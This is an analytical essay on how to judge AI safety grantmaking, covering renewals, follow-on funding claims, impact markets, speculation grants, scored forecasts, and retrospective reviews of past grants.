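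Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 for one year. It thought that its own assessment might be wrong, that MIRI drew thoughtful people into the field, and that MIRI deserved some support for having written about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review. It thought there was a case for anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year and chose the amount that best signalled its attitude, so the size of the grant was partly a message to other donors.

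MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far, "with a strong chance of renewal next year", and planned to double its research team again. Open Philanthropy had also said that a renewal was likely. That helped MIRI plan, but a renewal is weak evidence that a grant is working if the funder called it likely before seeing any new work. Open Philanthropy also set a harder test for two years later. To continue its support then, it would probably need a stronger case that the research was relevant, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some new kind of benefit.

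The first renewal came in October 2017 and was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. An outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, based on its advisers' views.

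The review was new evidence, because the outside academics had not assessed logical induction in 2016. But a funder that keeps asking reviewers will eventually find one who loves even a weak result. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of loving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will (1 − 0.9^10). Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and enthusiasm from one excellent reviewer can justify that. Its other reason for the increase had nothing to do with MIRI's work, so anyone who saw only that the annual amount had risen from $500,000 to $1.25 million could easily have mistaken the whole increase for praise of the research.

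Open Philanthropy then made two more grants. In February 2019, it gave $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. It saw the "basic pros and cons" much as it had before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. A year later, Open Philanthropy explained a grant of $7,703,750 in almost the same words. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists a lower figure, $6,243,750, so another donor may have paid the rest.

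The public reasons for $10.4 million of support therefore dated from 2016 and 2017. Neither announcement mentioned the conditions that Open Philanthropy had set for a renewal after two years. The committee may have had good new reasons, but outsiders learned only that it wanted to continue. A funder could fix this by publishing a paragraph at each renewal on what it has learned since the last grant and whether the grantee has met the conditions set then.

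### Longer grants that tolerate early failure

Stricter renewals would give funders better evidence, but they can also make researchers too cautious. In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for changing chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing he would probably lose his funding if it failed. The method worked, and when the NIH renewed the grant in 1984, its reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

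*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied whether more patient funding leads to more creative research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute typically appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and usually renews them at least once. If it decides not to renew an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years. A typical NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specific project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

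The researchers compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 winners of early-career prizes, who relied more on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before the appointments. They estimated that HHMI's support increased the number of papers by 39% and almost doubled the number among the most cited 1% in their field. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the year of publication. That suggests they took bigger risks, and that HHMI had not simply picked people who were about to do well at everything.

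HHMI ended support for 15.5% of scientists at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second. Better results clearly improved a scientist's chance of renewal only at the second review. This leniency may have encouraged bold research, but it also made passing the first review almost useless as evidence of what a scientist had achieved. If an AI safety funder promises to forgive early failure, its early renewals will be similarly poor evidence of what grantees have achieved.

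The study can't show how much of the benefit came from patience. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. HHMI's panels may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Azoulay and colleagues point out that HHMI accepts only exceptional scientists, so the same terms might work less well for a larger group.

The HHMI scientists did no better than the others for about three years, and pulled ahead only after four or five. An AI safety funder who expects very powerful AI sooner than that may not want to wait. The funder could still judge a first renewal by whether the grantee is seriously trying something difficult and reports failures honestly. HHMI's scientists thought their first review was about much the same thing. The funder could also copy HHMI's detailed feedback, which helps researchers abandon a bad idea before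 the money runs out.

### Timaeus and the 53-fold return

Later money from other funders, called follow-on funding, should be more independent evidence than a renewal. Manifund has gone further and treated it as a return on investment.

Timaeus began as a six-month project to study how structure develops inside AI models during training. In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave it $143,000, its first funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving made grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, the largest AI safety grant it had ever made.

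Manifund (2026) estimated what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute, but Manifund cautiously credited Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus had raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting. In an appeal for more regranting, Manifund (2026) used the same figure to argue that this one grant had made the whole programme worthwhile.

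The calculation leaves out dilution, which is the reduction in earlier investors' ownership when a company issues new shares to raise money. Manifund assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year, but did not reduce the early backers' stake accordingly. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year from 2024 to 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept only 51% of their original stake (0.8³). The result also depends heavily on how much of Resolution's grant Timaeus deserves credit for.

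| Share of the $160 million credited to Timaeus | Increase since 2023 | Value of the $143,000 | Value after dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13-fold | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 10% | 27-fold | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | 53-fold | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | 133-fold | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

The grant would pay back Manifund's regranting budget if Timaeus deserved at least 14% of the credit, or at least 27% after accounting for dilution. Manifund used 20% and did not adjust for dilution, so its headline claim would not hold with that adjustment.

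### Why money raised is not a benefit

A more serious problem is that for a charity, money raised is a cost. A company's share price rises when investors expect it to earn more, whereas Coefficient Giving will spend its $160 million to get Resolution's research. If another group could do the same research for $16 million, funding it would be a much better use of money, but Manifund's method would give that group's early backers a tenth of the return.

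Coefficient Giving's decision to grant $160 million shows that it expects the research to be worth at least that much, but it could have spent the money on other safety work. Suppose Resolution will produce 10% more value than the next best use of the money. The grant then adds $16 million of value, of which Timaeus's 20% is $3.2 million. If the 2023 funders deserved all the credit for that, the regrantors' part would be about $760,000, or five times what they paid. That would still be an excellent result, but only a tenth of the advertised one. If Resolution is worse than the alternative, the value added is negative, however large the grant was.

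Later grants can also grow for reasons that have little to do with the grantee. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so a group that kept the same share of it would have raised more than three times as much even if its work had not improved. The funder has also encouraged some grantees to propose bigger plans. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a senior staff member took pride in these cases and named Redwood Research as one example.

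An early grant can also help cause the later ones. It pays for the first results, gives the founders time to write applications, and shows other funders that somebody has already taken the risk. In the Dutch study described earlier, narrowly winning one grant made winning the next much more likely, with no detectable improvement in research. Timaeus may therefore have received later funding partly because it had received early funding. To that extent, the later funding is an effect of Manifund's grant but not independent evidence that the regrantors chose well.

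A donor can ask Coefficient Giving's staff whether they studied Timaeus's work or mainly noticed that respected people already backed it.

The more modest claim that Manifund got Timaeus started months sooner is easier to defend, and Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, supports it. Manifund argues that a few months may matter a lot if the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when AI takes over AI research. A funder could ask what Timaeus produced in those extra months and whether the head start improved its later work or only made it happen earlier.

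### How impact markets work

Manifund would like grant funding to work like startup investing, through an impact market. Investors pay for a project at the start and receive certificates that entitle them to a share of any later reward. Once the project has produced results, a large funder buys the certificates for what it thinks those results are worth. Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed versions of the idea.

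Suppose a project costs $10,000, and an investor thinks it has a 25% chance of producing something that a funder will later buy for $60,000. The certificates are worth $15,000 on average, so the investor pays the $10,000. If the project fails, the investor loses the money and the funder pays nothing. The funder no longer has to guess which projects will succeed, and people who are good at guessing end up with more money to invest.

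Manifund ran its first trial with a blogger who was tired of choosing grants himself. He and a few others were the final judges of 18 small projects related to forecasting. Investors put in about $34,000, of which $8,000 went to one project, almost all of it from a relative of its founder. The other 17 projects received about $26,000, and the judges valued their results at roughly $21,000 to $31,000. Investors in those projects therefore probably came close to breaking even. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but it doesn't show that they could choose better than an ordinary grantmaker.

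The judges still had to guess about the future. One valued an unfinished project at around $50,000 because it had a small chance of being worth more than $1 million. Another thought that price was crazy for a few designs and some computer code. A different project had promised code, data and a paper but had delivered none of them by the evaluation. Some critics concluded that the investors had mostly been predicting the judges' tastes. The judges could have stated those tastes at the start, which might have saved the $8,000 that went to a project they didn't want.

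The trial also had practical problems. Only wealthy, legally approved investors could take part. One founder set such a high price that nobody invested, and another sold his whole project too cheaply. After the first round of investment, Manifund had to wait six months before the projects were ready to judge, and it turned to regranting in the meantime.

Few people have taken up the idea since. One of Manifund's founders proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and other well-known supporters, and nobody signed up. He concluded that small markets are not worth the complication, because few people have an investor's judgement and those who do are hard to coordinate. He now suggests that many founders start ordinary companies instead, since funders can buy shares in them under existing law and large funders can pay them prizes for good work. He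 still thinks impact markets are the best way yet found to coordinate charity on a large scale.

Taxes are another obstacle. A $100 gift costs a donor $50 after tax if they can deduct it at a 50% rate. If certificates are not deductible, the same donor would have to get at least $50 back from a $100 certificate to do as well. Investors also need to believe that a rich buyer will still be there when the results arrive, which is hard to count on when the work is meant to prevent a catastrophe that may be years away.

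Impact markets also don't solve the problem of invisible success. A buyer who pays after two years has to rely on papers, adoption and reputation, just as a grantmaker does, so investors will look for projects that do well on those measures.

Certificates can also reward dangerous projects, because their price can't fall below zero. A project with a 50% chance of doing $100,000 worth of good and a 50% chance of doing $200,000 worth of harm does $50,000 of harm on average, but its certificates are worth $50,000 because investors don't pay for the damage. The final buyer could refuse to reward projects that had looked dangerous from the start, even if they turned out well. But somebody would then have to judge the original decision, which impact markets were supposed to make unnecessary.

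### Speculation grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a simpler version in which nobody makes a personal profit. By February 2025, about 40 "speculators" could recommend quick grants from a combined budget of around $20 million of Jaan Tallinn's money, up from $4 million at the start. A grant can come through in as little as a week, and SFF's evaluators assess it in the next regular funding round. The speculator's budget then grows or shrinks depending on how the evaluators judge the grant.

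SFF gives the example of Alice, a speculator with a budget of $200,000. She recommends $50,000 for an imaginary Beta Institute, leaving her $150,000. In the next round, the evaluators compare her grant with the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in that round, and decide that the $50,000 was worth as much as $33,000 spent that well. Tallinn decides how much to put into rewarding speculators. In the example he pays three times the assessed value of their grants, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends up with $249,000.

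If Tallinn had paid only the assessed value, the same grant would have left Alice with $183,000. A larger budget may therefore be due more to a generous donor than to good judgement, so comparing speculators within the same round is more useful. Alice's budget only determines how much SFF plans to listen to her advice, and she can't use the money herself.

The system fixes one of the main weaknesses of renewals because other people judge Alice's choice. If she is an evaluator in that round, SFF removes her scores before it values her grant. The system also gives her a numerical record, which most grantmakers lack.

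However, the next round may be only a few months away, before the Beta Institute has had time to achieve much. Alice's best strategy is to back groups that the evaluators will like, and the evaluators may know the same people and share her blind spots. SFF lets her spend some of her budget on groups they are unlikely to value, but she will probably have less to spend afterwards. SFF could reduce this penalty by settling half of each grant in the next round and the other half two or three years later, when evaluators can look at work done since Alice made her choice.

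## Forecasts written down and scored later

The Survival and Flourishing Fund scores its speculators against its evaluators' opinions. A funder can also score grantmakers against events, if the grantmakers write down what they expect from a grant, how likely it is, and by when. For example, a grantmaker could give FAR.AI an 80% chance of delivering its manipulation tests within a year, and a 30% chance of seeing a company change a model because of them within two years. Nobody can score the claim that a grant will lower the chance of catastrophe, but shorter-term forecasts like these can give a funder its first results within months.

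These forecasts test how well the grantmaker understands the grantee. If FAR.AI delivers on time as predicted, the grantmaker was right about its staff and plans, but even ten years of accurate forecasts like this wouldn't show that the grants made AI safer.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a grantmaker makes ten forecasts at 70% and seven come true, those forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

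The Brier score is a common measure of overall accuracy. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and what happened:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the seven successes adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each of the three failures adds 0.7² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

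Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a grantmaker believes a project has a 70% chance of success but writes 90% to make the grant look stronger, their expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81).

Good calibration alone isn't very useful. Suppose five of ten grantees will meet their targets. Ann gives each of them a 50% chance. Bob gives 80% to five grantees, four of whom succeed, and 20% to the other five, one of whom succeeds. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Bob can help a funder choose between the grantees. He has better resolution, which is the ability to separate events that will happen from events that won't. The Brier score combines both qualities:

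BS = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

The last term, b(1 − b), depends only on b, the share of the events that happened. Ann scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and Bob scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. The grantmaker who said 70% ten times scored 0.21, which looks better than Ann's score but reflects no more skill, because b(1 − b) is 0.21 when seven events in ten happen. A funder should therefore compare any Brier score with b(1 − b) before treating it as evidence of skill.

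### Open Philanthropy's predictions up to 2022

Open Philanthropy began making numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) analysed the results up to March 2022 across all the causes the funder supported.

Grantmakers could add predictions to the document recommending a grant, and most spent seconds or minutes on each one. They later marked each prediction true or false, usually while investigating a renewal. Some predictions were about plain events, such as whether a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. Others were about opinions, such as whether the funder would want to renew the grant, which the grantmaker can help bring about, or whether a trusted expert would call the work "very good" after two years.

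By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due. Of these, they had marked 382 true and 361 false, and left 115 unassessed, for instance because the wording was too vague. The other 487 were overdue for scoring.

| Stated confidence | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
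| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The predictions were well calibrated across most of the range, but only five of the eight most confident ones came true. Although eight is a small sample, there would have been a less than 1% chance of five or fewer coming true if those predictions had deserved 95% confidence. One reader pointed out that the results at both ends of the scale leaned towards overconfidence, even where an individual result could have been due to chance.

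The average Brier score was 0.217. About half the predictions came true, so always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Open Philanthropy calculated its resolution as 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Its staff had a good idea of how many predictions would fail but a much weaker idea of which ones. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament about world events, untrained first-year participants scored 0.21. But they answered different questions and could update their forecasts, which the grantmakers never did.

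Prieto relayed a colleague's explanation that people can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their own knowledge, but good resolution takes research. Grantmakers may also have chosen to forecast the things they were least sure about. Prieto doubted that longer research would be worth the time. That seems right for a $100,000 grant, but less so for a $160 million one, where a day spent on the most important forecasts would cost almost nothing compared with the grant.

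Long-range predictions were about as accurate as short-range ones. That is encouraging, but only 13% were made four or more years ahead, and grantmakers may have avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard. On PredictionBook, a website where users choose their own questions, long-range forecasts even score better than short-range ones.

Prieto also admitted that the person who made a prediction usually scored it. Grantmakers could choose easy questions or interpret unclear results in their own favour, perhaps without noticing. The scored predictions were not a random sample, since many predictions overdue for scoring belonged to active grants that might be renewed. He had formed all his hypotheses after looking at the data.

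Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so the record contains almost no evidence on whether grantmakers can foresee harm, an ability that mattered a lot in the case of OpenAI.

A funder could deal with the first of these biases by asking a colleague to choose some of the questions and somebody else to score them. In 2022, Open Philanthropy was trying out having colleagues choose questions, but found this hard to expand because an outsider needs a lot of context, most of it confidential, to ask a good question.

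### Newer evidence

The study ended before the release of ChatGPT and the large increase in AI safety funding. At that point, another 1,448 predictions had not yet come due. About three quarters of all the predictions were for less than three years ahead, so most of those 1,448 should have an answer by now. Their scores, with the AI grants shown separately, would be far more useful to donors than the old scores.

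On 30 March 2026, Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for forecasting research and tools. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and its grantmakers still often make predictions about their own grants.

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) examined 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had known outcomes. Likely events happened slightly less often than its researchers expected and unlikely ones slightly more often, so they too were a little overconfident. For example, events they gave an average probability of 17% happened 25% of the time.

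GiveWell learned more from the forecasts it could not score. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. GiveWell found that both its staff and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. For AI safety grants, this optimism could matter more than a small error in calibration, because tests that arrive after a regulator's deadline may be worth very little.

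### Why some fund managers don't forecast

A manager of the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, once explained why they normally made no specific forecasts about grants. They found it "hard and scary" to turn a hope into a question with a clear answer, and expected finding reasonable measures to take more effort than deciding whether the grant was good. They preferred to recognise success when they saw it, though they felt vaguely guilty about this. Some colleagues did write down what they would like to see from a grant, and one made a forecast about a grant to a climate group.

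Muehlhauser (2019) acknowledged in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasting questions were imprecise, because the things that mattered most to a decision were impossible to define exactly or took too much effort to define. A grantmaker who insists on precise questions may end up forecasting hires and publication dates rather than whether the research is any good.

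But a grantmaker who waits to recognise success can also change their idea of it once the results are in. An easy compromise is to name a judge in advance, so that the score still depends on an opinion, but one that the grantmaker can't supply. For example, the forecast might give a 40% chance that a particular researcher outside the fund, after reading the grantee's papers in two years, will think the papers changed how people work on the problem.

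### Targets with probabilities from the grantee

Grantees can make the forecasts too, by putting a probability on each target they agree with a donor before payment. One adviser to large donors has both sides score the targets once a year and leave the failures in. In 2025 the adviser agreed a list with an American climate advocacy group that included these:

| Target | Group's probability |
|---|---|
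| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Protect an energy department loan subsidy and other department funding | 25% |
| Get a bill on emissions intensity, the PROVE IT Act, through the House by January 2027 | 20% |
| Get the same bill through the Senate by January 2027 | 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan bill to reform permits by January 2027 | 65% |
| If that fails, lay the groundwork for the next Congress, provided Democrats control the House | 75% |

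Giving each target a probability makes it harder to oversell a project. A donor will read a fundraiser's list of six impressive laws differently if the staff think each has a 20% chance. If every target has a 95% chance, the adviser asks whether the group is being too cautious or has chosen targets that don't matter. The adviser thinks donors should care more about calibration than about how many targets a group meets, and this approach suits hits-based giving.

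Some of these targets are easier to check than others. Anyone can look up whether a bill passed the House, but almost any group could say it had laid the groundwork for something. The list also gives no probability that the PROVE IT Act will pass both chambers. That probability can't be more than 20%, and would be 6% if the two votes were independent.

A single grantee also makes too few forecasts for a donor to judge its calibration. If a group's 70% forecasts each have only a 50% chance of coming true, there is still a 17% chance that at least seven out of ten will. The donor can learn more by pooling forecasts from many grantees, or from the same one over several years.

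The adviser answered the objection that such lists take up too much of a grantee's time by saying that reporting on the climate group's targets would take less than ten minutes, because each bill either passed or didn't. Quick reporting doesn't reduce the time spent negotiating with each funder. The adviser also suggested that funders agree on shared targets among themselves, since a grantee has little power to make them do it. This would be fairer than leaving the work to the organisation that needs the money.

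A larger weakness is that these forecasts cover what Congress will do but not how much the group will influence it. A permit bill counts as a success even if it would have passed without the group. Estimating a grant's effect requires two forecasts, one assuming the group gets the money and one assuming it doesn't.

### FutureSearch's forecasts with and without a grant

In the summer of 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, tried this on 18 AI safety proposals. Its AI system estimated each project's chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of what the project wanted, or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. The system ran an average of 78 searches per proposal.

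A project counted as successful if, by the end of 2028, a named outsider had taken a costly, publicly documented step that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch defined that step separately for each project.

| Project | What counts as success | Full request | Chance with $0 | Chance with full amount | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of certain foreign parliaments sign its statements | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 31 |
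| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outside body uses or cites its method for verifying AI training | $2,470,000 | 11% | 27% | 16 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document use of its tools | $1,960,000 | 21% | 31% | 10 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
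| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |

The difference between the forecasts with and without the money estimates the grant's effect. The forecast at $0 allows for other donors stepping in. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* explains why the usual question of how likely a project is to succeed if a donor funds it gives the wrong answer. Donors tend to fund projects they think will succeed, so a donation is evidence that a project is good as well as a help to it. The forecaster therefore has to imagine the same project with and without the money.

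The Tarbell Center has the best chance of success in the table, but a grant would hardly change it, because the centre already has a budget of several million dollars. FutureSearch warns that the gains from funding do not rank the projects. AI Safety Camp gains 10 points for $50,000 and Transluce gains 10 for almost $2 million, but two camp projects finding users may matter much less than two AI companies relying on a tool to test their models. The forecasts for partial funding are also useful, because they show that ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points and the next $750,000 adds only 16.

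The strict definition of success strongly affects the numbers. According to FutureSearch, many AI companies and institutes already use Transluce's tools privately, and the main obstacle to meeting the definition is that they rarely name such tools in public. For many proposals, the system lowered its estimates slightly because official bodies are reluctant to credit outsiders. The AI Futures Project, another of the 18, could not count citations of its best-known report, *AI 2027*, because the report came out before the August 2026 cutoff.

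Clear criteria make it possible to score the forecasts, but for several projects the forecast is mostly about whether people will cite the work. Funding Transluce would raise its chance of success partly by paying for a campaign to get companies to disclose more about their testing. The campaign might be worthwhile, but it would raise the score even if nobody used the tools more. A policy group that works through private conversations would score poorly however much it achieved.

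The system also made mistakes that a phone call could have prevented. It missed that the head of the GPAI Policy Lab sits on a scientific panel that advises the EU on its AI Act. Claude Code, a general AI agent that FutureSearch ran for comparison, found this and gave the project a 28% chance without the donation, compared with FutureSearch's 11%. That 17-point difference is larger than the grant's whole estimated effect. For ControlAI, the agent estimated 55% and FutureSearch 39%, because the agent accepted the group's own count of its supporters. Timaeus probably should not have been on the list, since it had already merged into Resolution.

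FutureSearch is confident in its system because it has done well on thousands of other questions. But each of these projects will receive only one amount of money, so nobody can score more than one of its three forecasts, and nobody can score the gap between forecasts. A large funder could test the gaps together by choosing at random which of many similar proposals to fund. Across the 18 projects, full funding raised the average forecast chance of success from 33% to 47%. By the formula given earlier for comparing two groups, reliably detecting a difference of that size would require about 180 funded and 180 unfunded projects.

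Experiments outside AI safety give some idea of how well people forecast effects. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* describes a plan to compare forecasters with academics and the public. In the resulting study, 511 participants predicted the effects of seven randomised trials that followed people for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than the public. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) compared forecasts with results for 66 research projects. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a fairly good guide to which effects would be larger. If AI forecasters share this tendency, donors should trust the order of FutureSearch's gaps more than their size.

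### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

Most grant forecasts cover a few years, but the danger the grants are meant to prevent may be further away. Muehlhauser looked for evidence that anyone can forecast ten or more years ahead, but learned very little from past attempts. Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but nobody had collected the data needed to check them.

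Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Researchers seldom had forecasts from a simple method to compare against, so they could not tell whether the questions were easy. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their answers.

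Disputes over how well past forecasters did can be hard to settle. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a review in which 38 to 39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods. Without stated probabilities, these figures don't show how wrong the forecasters were. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky relied on a check of predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, instead took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that their record was quite bad. Their choice of forecasters may explain much of the disagreement.

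*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) avoided several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 people how likely particular countries were to openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to borders. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a simple rule that always predicted the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

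| Subject and years ahead | Specialists | Others | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts got worse with time but still beat the rule after 25 years. Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons. Looking 25 years ahead, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired them and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in borders did no better than anyone else.

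This is evidence that some long-range forecasting works, but it covers slow, rare changes, and only three countries acquired nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history", and the 2020s have been far from placid for AI.

Luck also helped the forecasters' scores, which matters to anyone trying to prevent catastrophes. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war happened, but they would have scored worse if one had. That one outcome can't show whether their low estimate was wise.

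Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of unlikely events with the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose a catastrophe occurs after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A funder that doesn't want its staff to dismiss small risks should use the logarithmic score for questions about them.

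Accuracy on short-range questions would be useful if it showed whose long-range views to trust. A 2022 tournament asked 169 people, including experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests), about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

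People who did better on the 38 questions did not have noticeably different views about the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from people who did worse. A grantmaker who has predicted hires, papers and new laws very well may therefore be no better than a colleague at judging how dangerous AI is. The tournament's next set of questions can be scored in 2030, which will test whether accuracy over eight years is a better guide.

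## Reviews of past grants

A funder can learn something from its 2019 grants without waiting until 2030 by finding out what the grantees did with the money. Few AI safety funders have published such reviews, and those that have been published are hard to interpret because a hits-based funder expects most of its grants to fail.

### How many failures to expect

If each grant has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a large success, a fund that makes 24 grants has a 29% chance of having no large successes (0.95^24). If the chance is 1 in 10, the fund still has an 8% chance of having none (0.9^24). Having no large successes is therefore fairly weak evidence against a fund. If a donor thought a fund was equally likely to be good, with 1 in 20 grants becoming large successes, or poor, with 1 in 50, seeing none in 24 grants should lower their confidence that it is good from 50% to 32%.

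A fund that succeeds one time in 20 has to make 59 grants before it has a 95% chance of at least one success. A donor would need about 430 grants from each of two funds to tell one that succeeds one time in 10 from one that succeeds one time in 20, by the formula given earlier for comparing two groups. Coefficient Giving made over 200 technical safety grants in 2025, so it could reach that number in about two years, but a small fund might need decades.

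The size of a fund's successes can matter more than their number. Suppose one fund makes 20 grants of $100,000, of which 19 achieve nothing and one is worth $5 million. That fund produces $2.50 of value per dollar spent. Another fund makes 20 grants of the same size, and 12 succeed, but each success is worth only $150,000. The second fund has a more impressive list of successes, but it produces only 90 cents of value per dollar.

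### The Long-Term Future Fund's grants of 2018 and 2019

Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) reviews the grants that the fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums and consulted few other people, aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time". He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because he thought he had a conflict of interest, and sorted the other 23 into five categories.

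| Result | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The true share could be as high as 74% if the six grants with very little information all went well. Those six averaged about $48,000, compared with about $30,000 for the rest.

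Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information about a grant as a sign of failure. He corrected this when he followed up on some of these grants and found that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Anyone who searches the internet for a grantee's results, or has an AI system do it, could make the same mistake.

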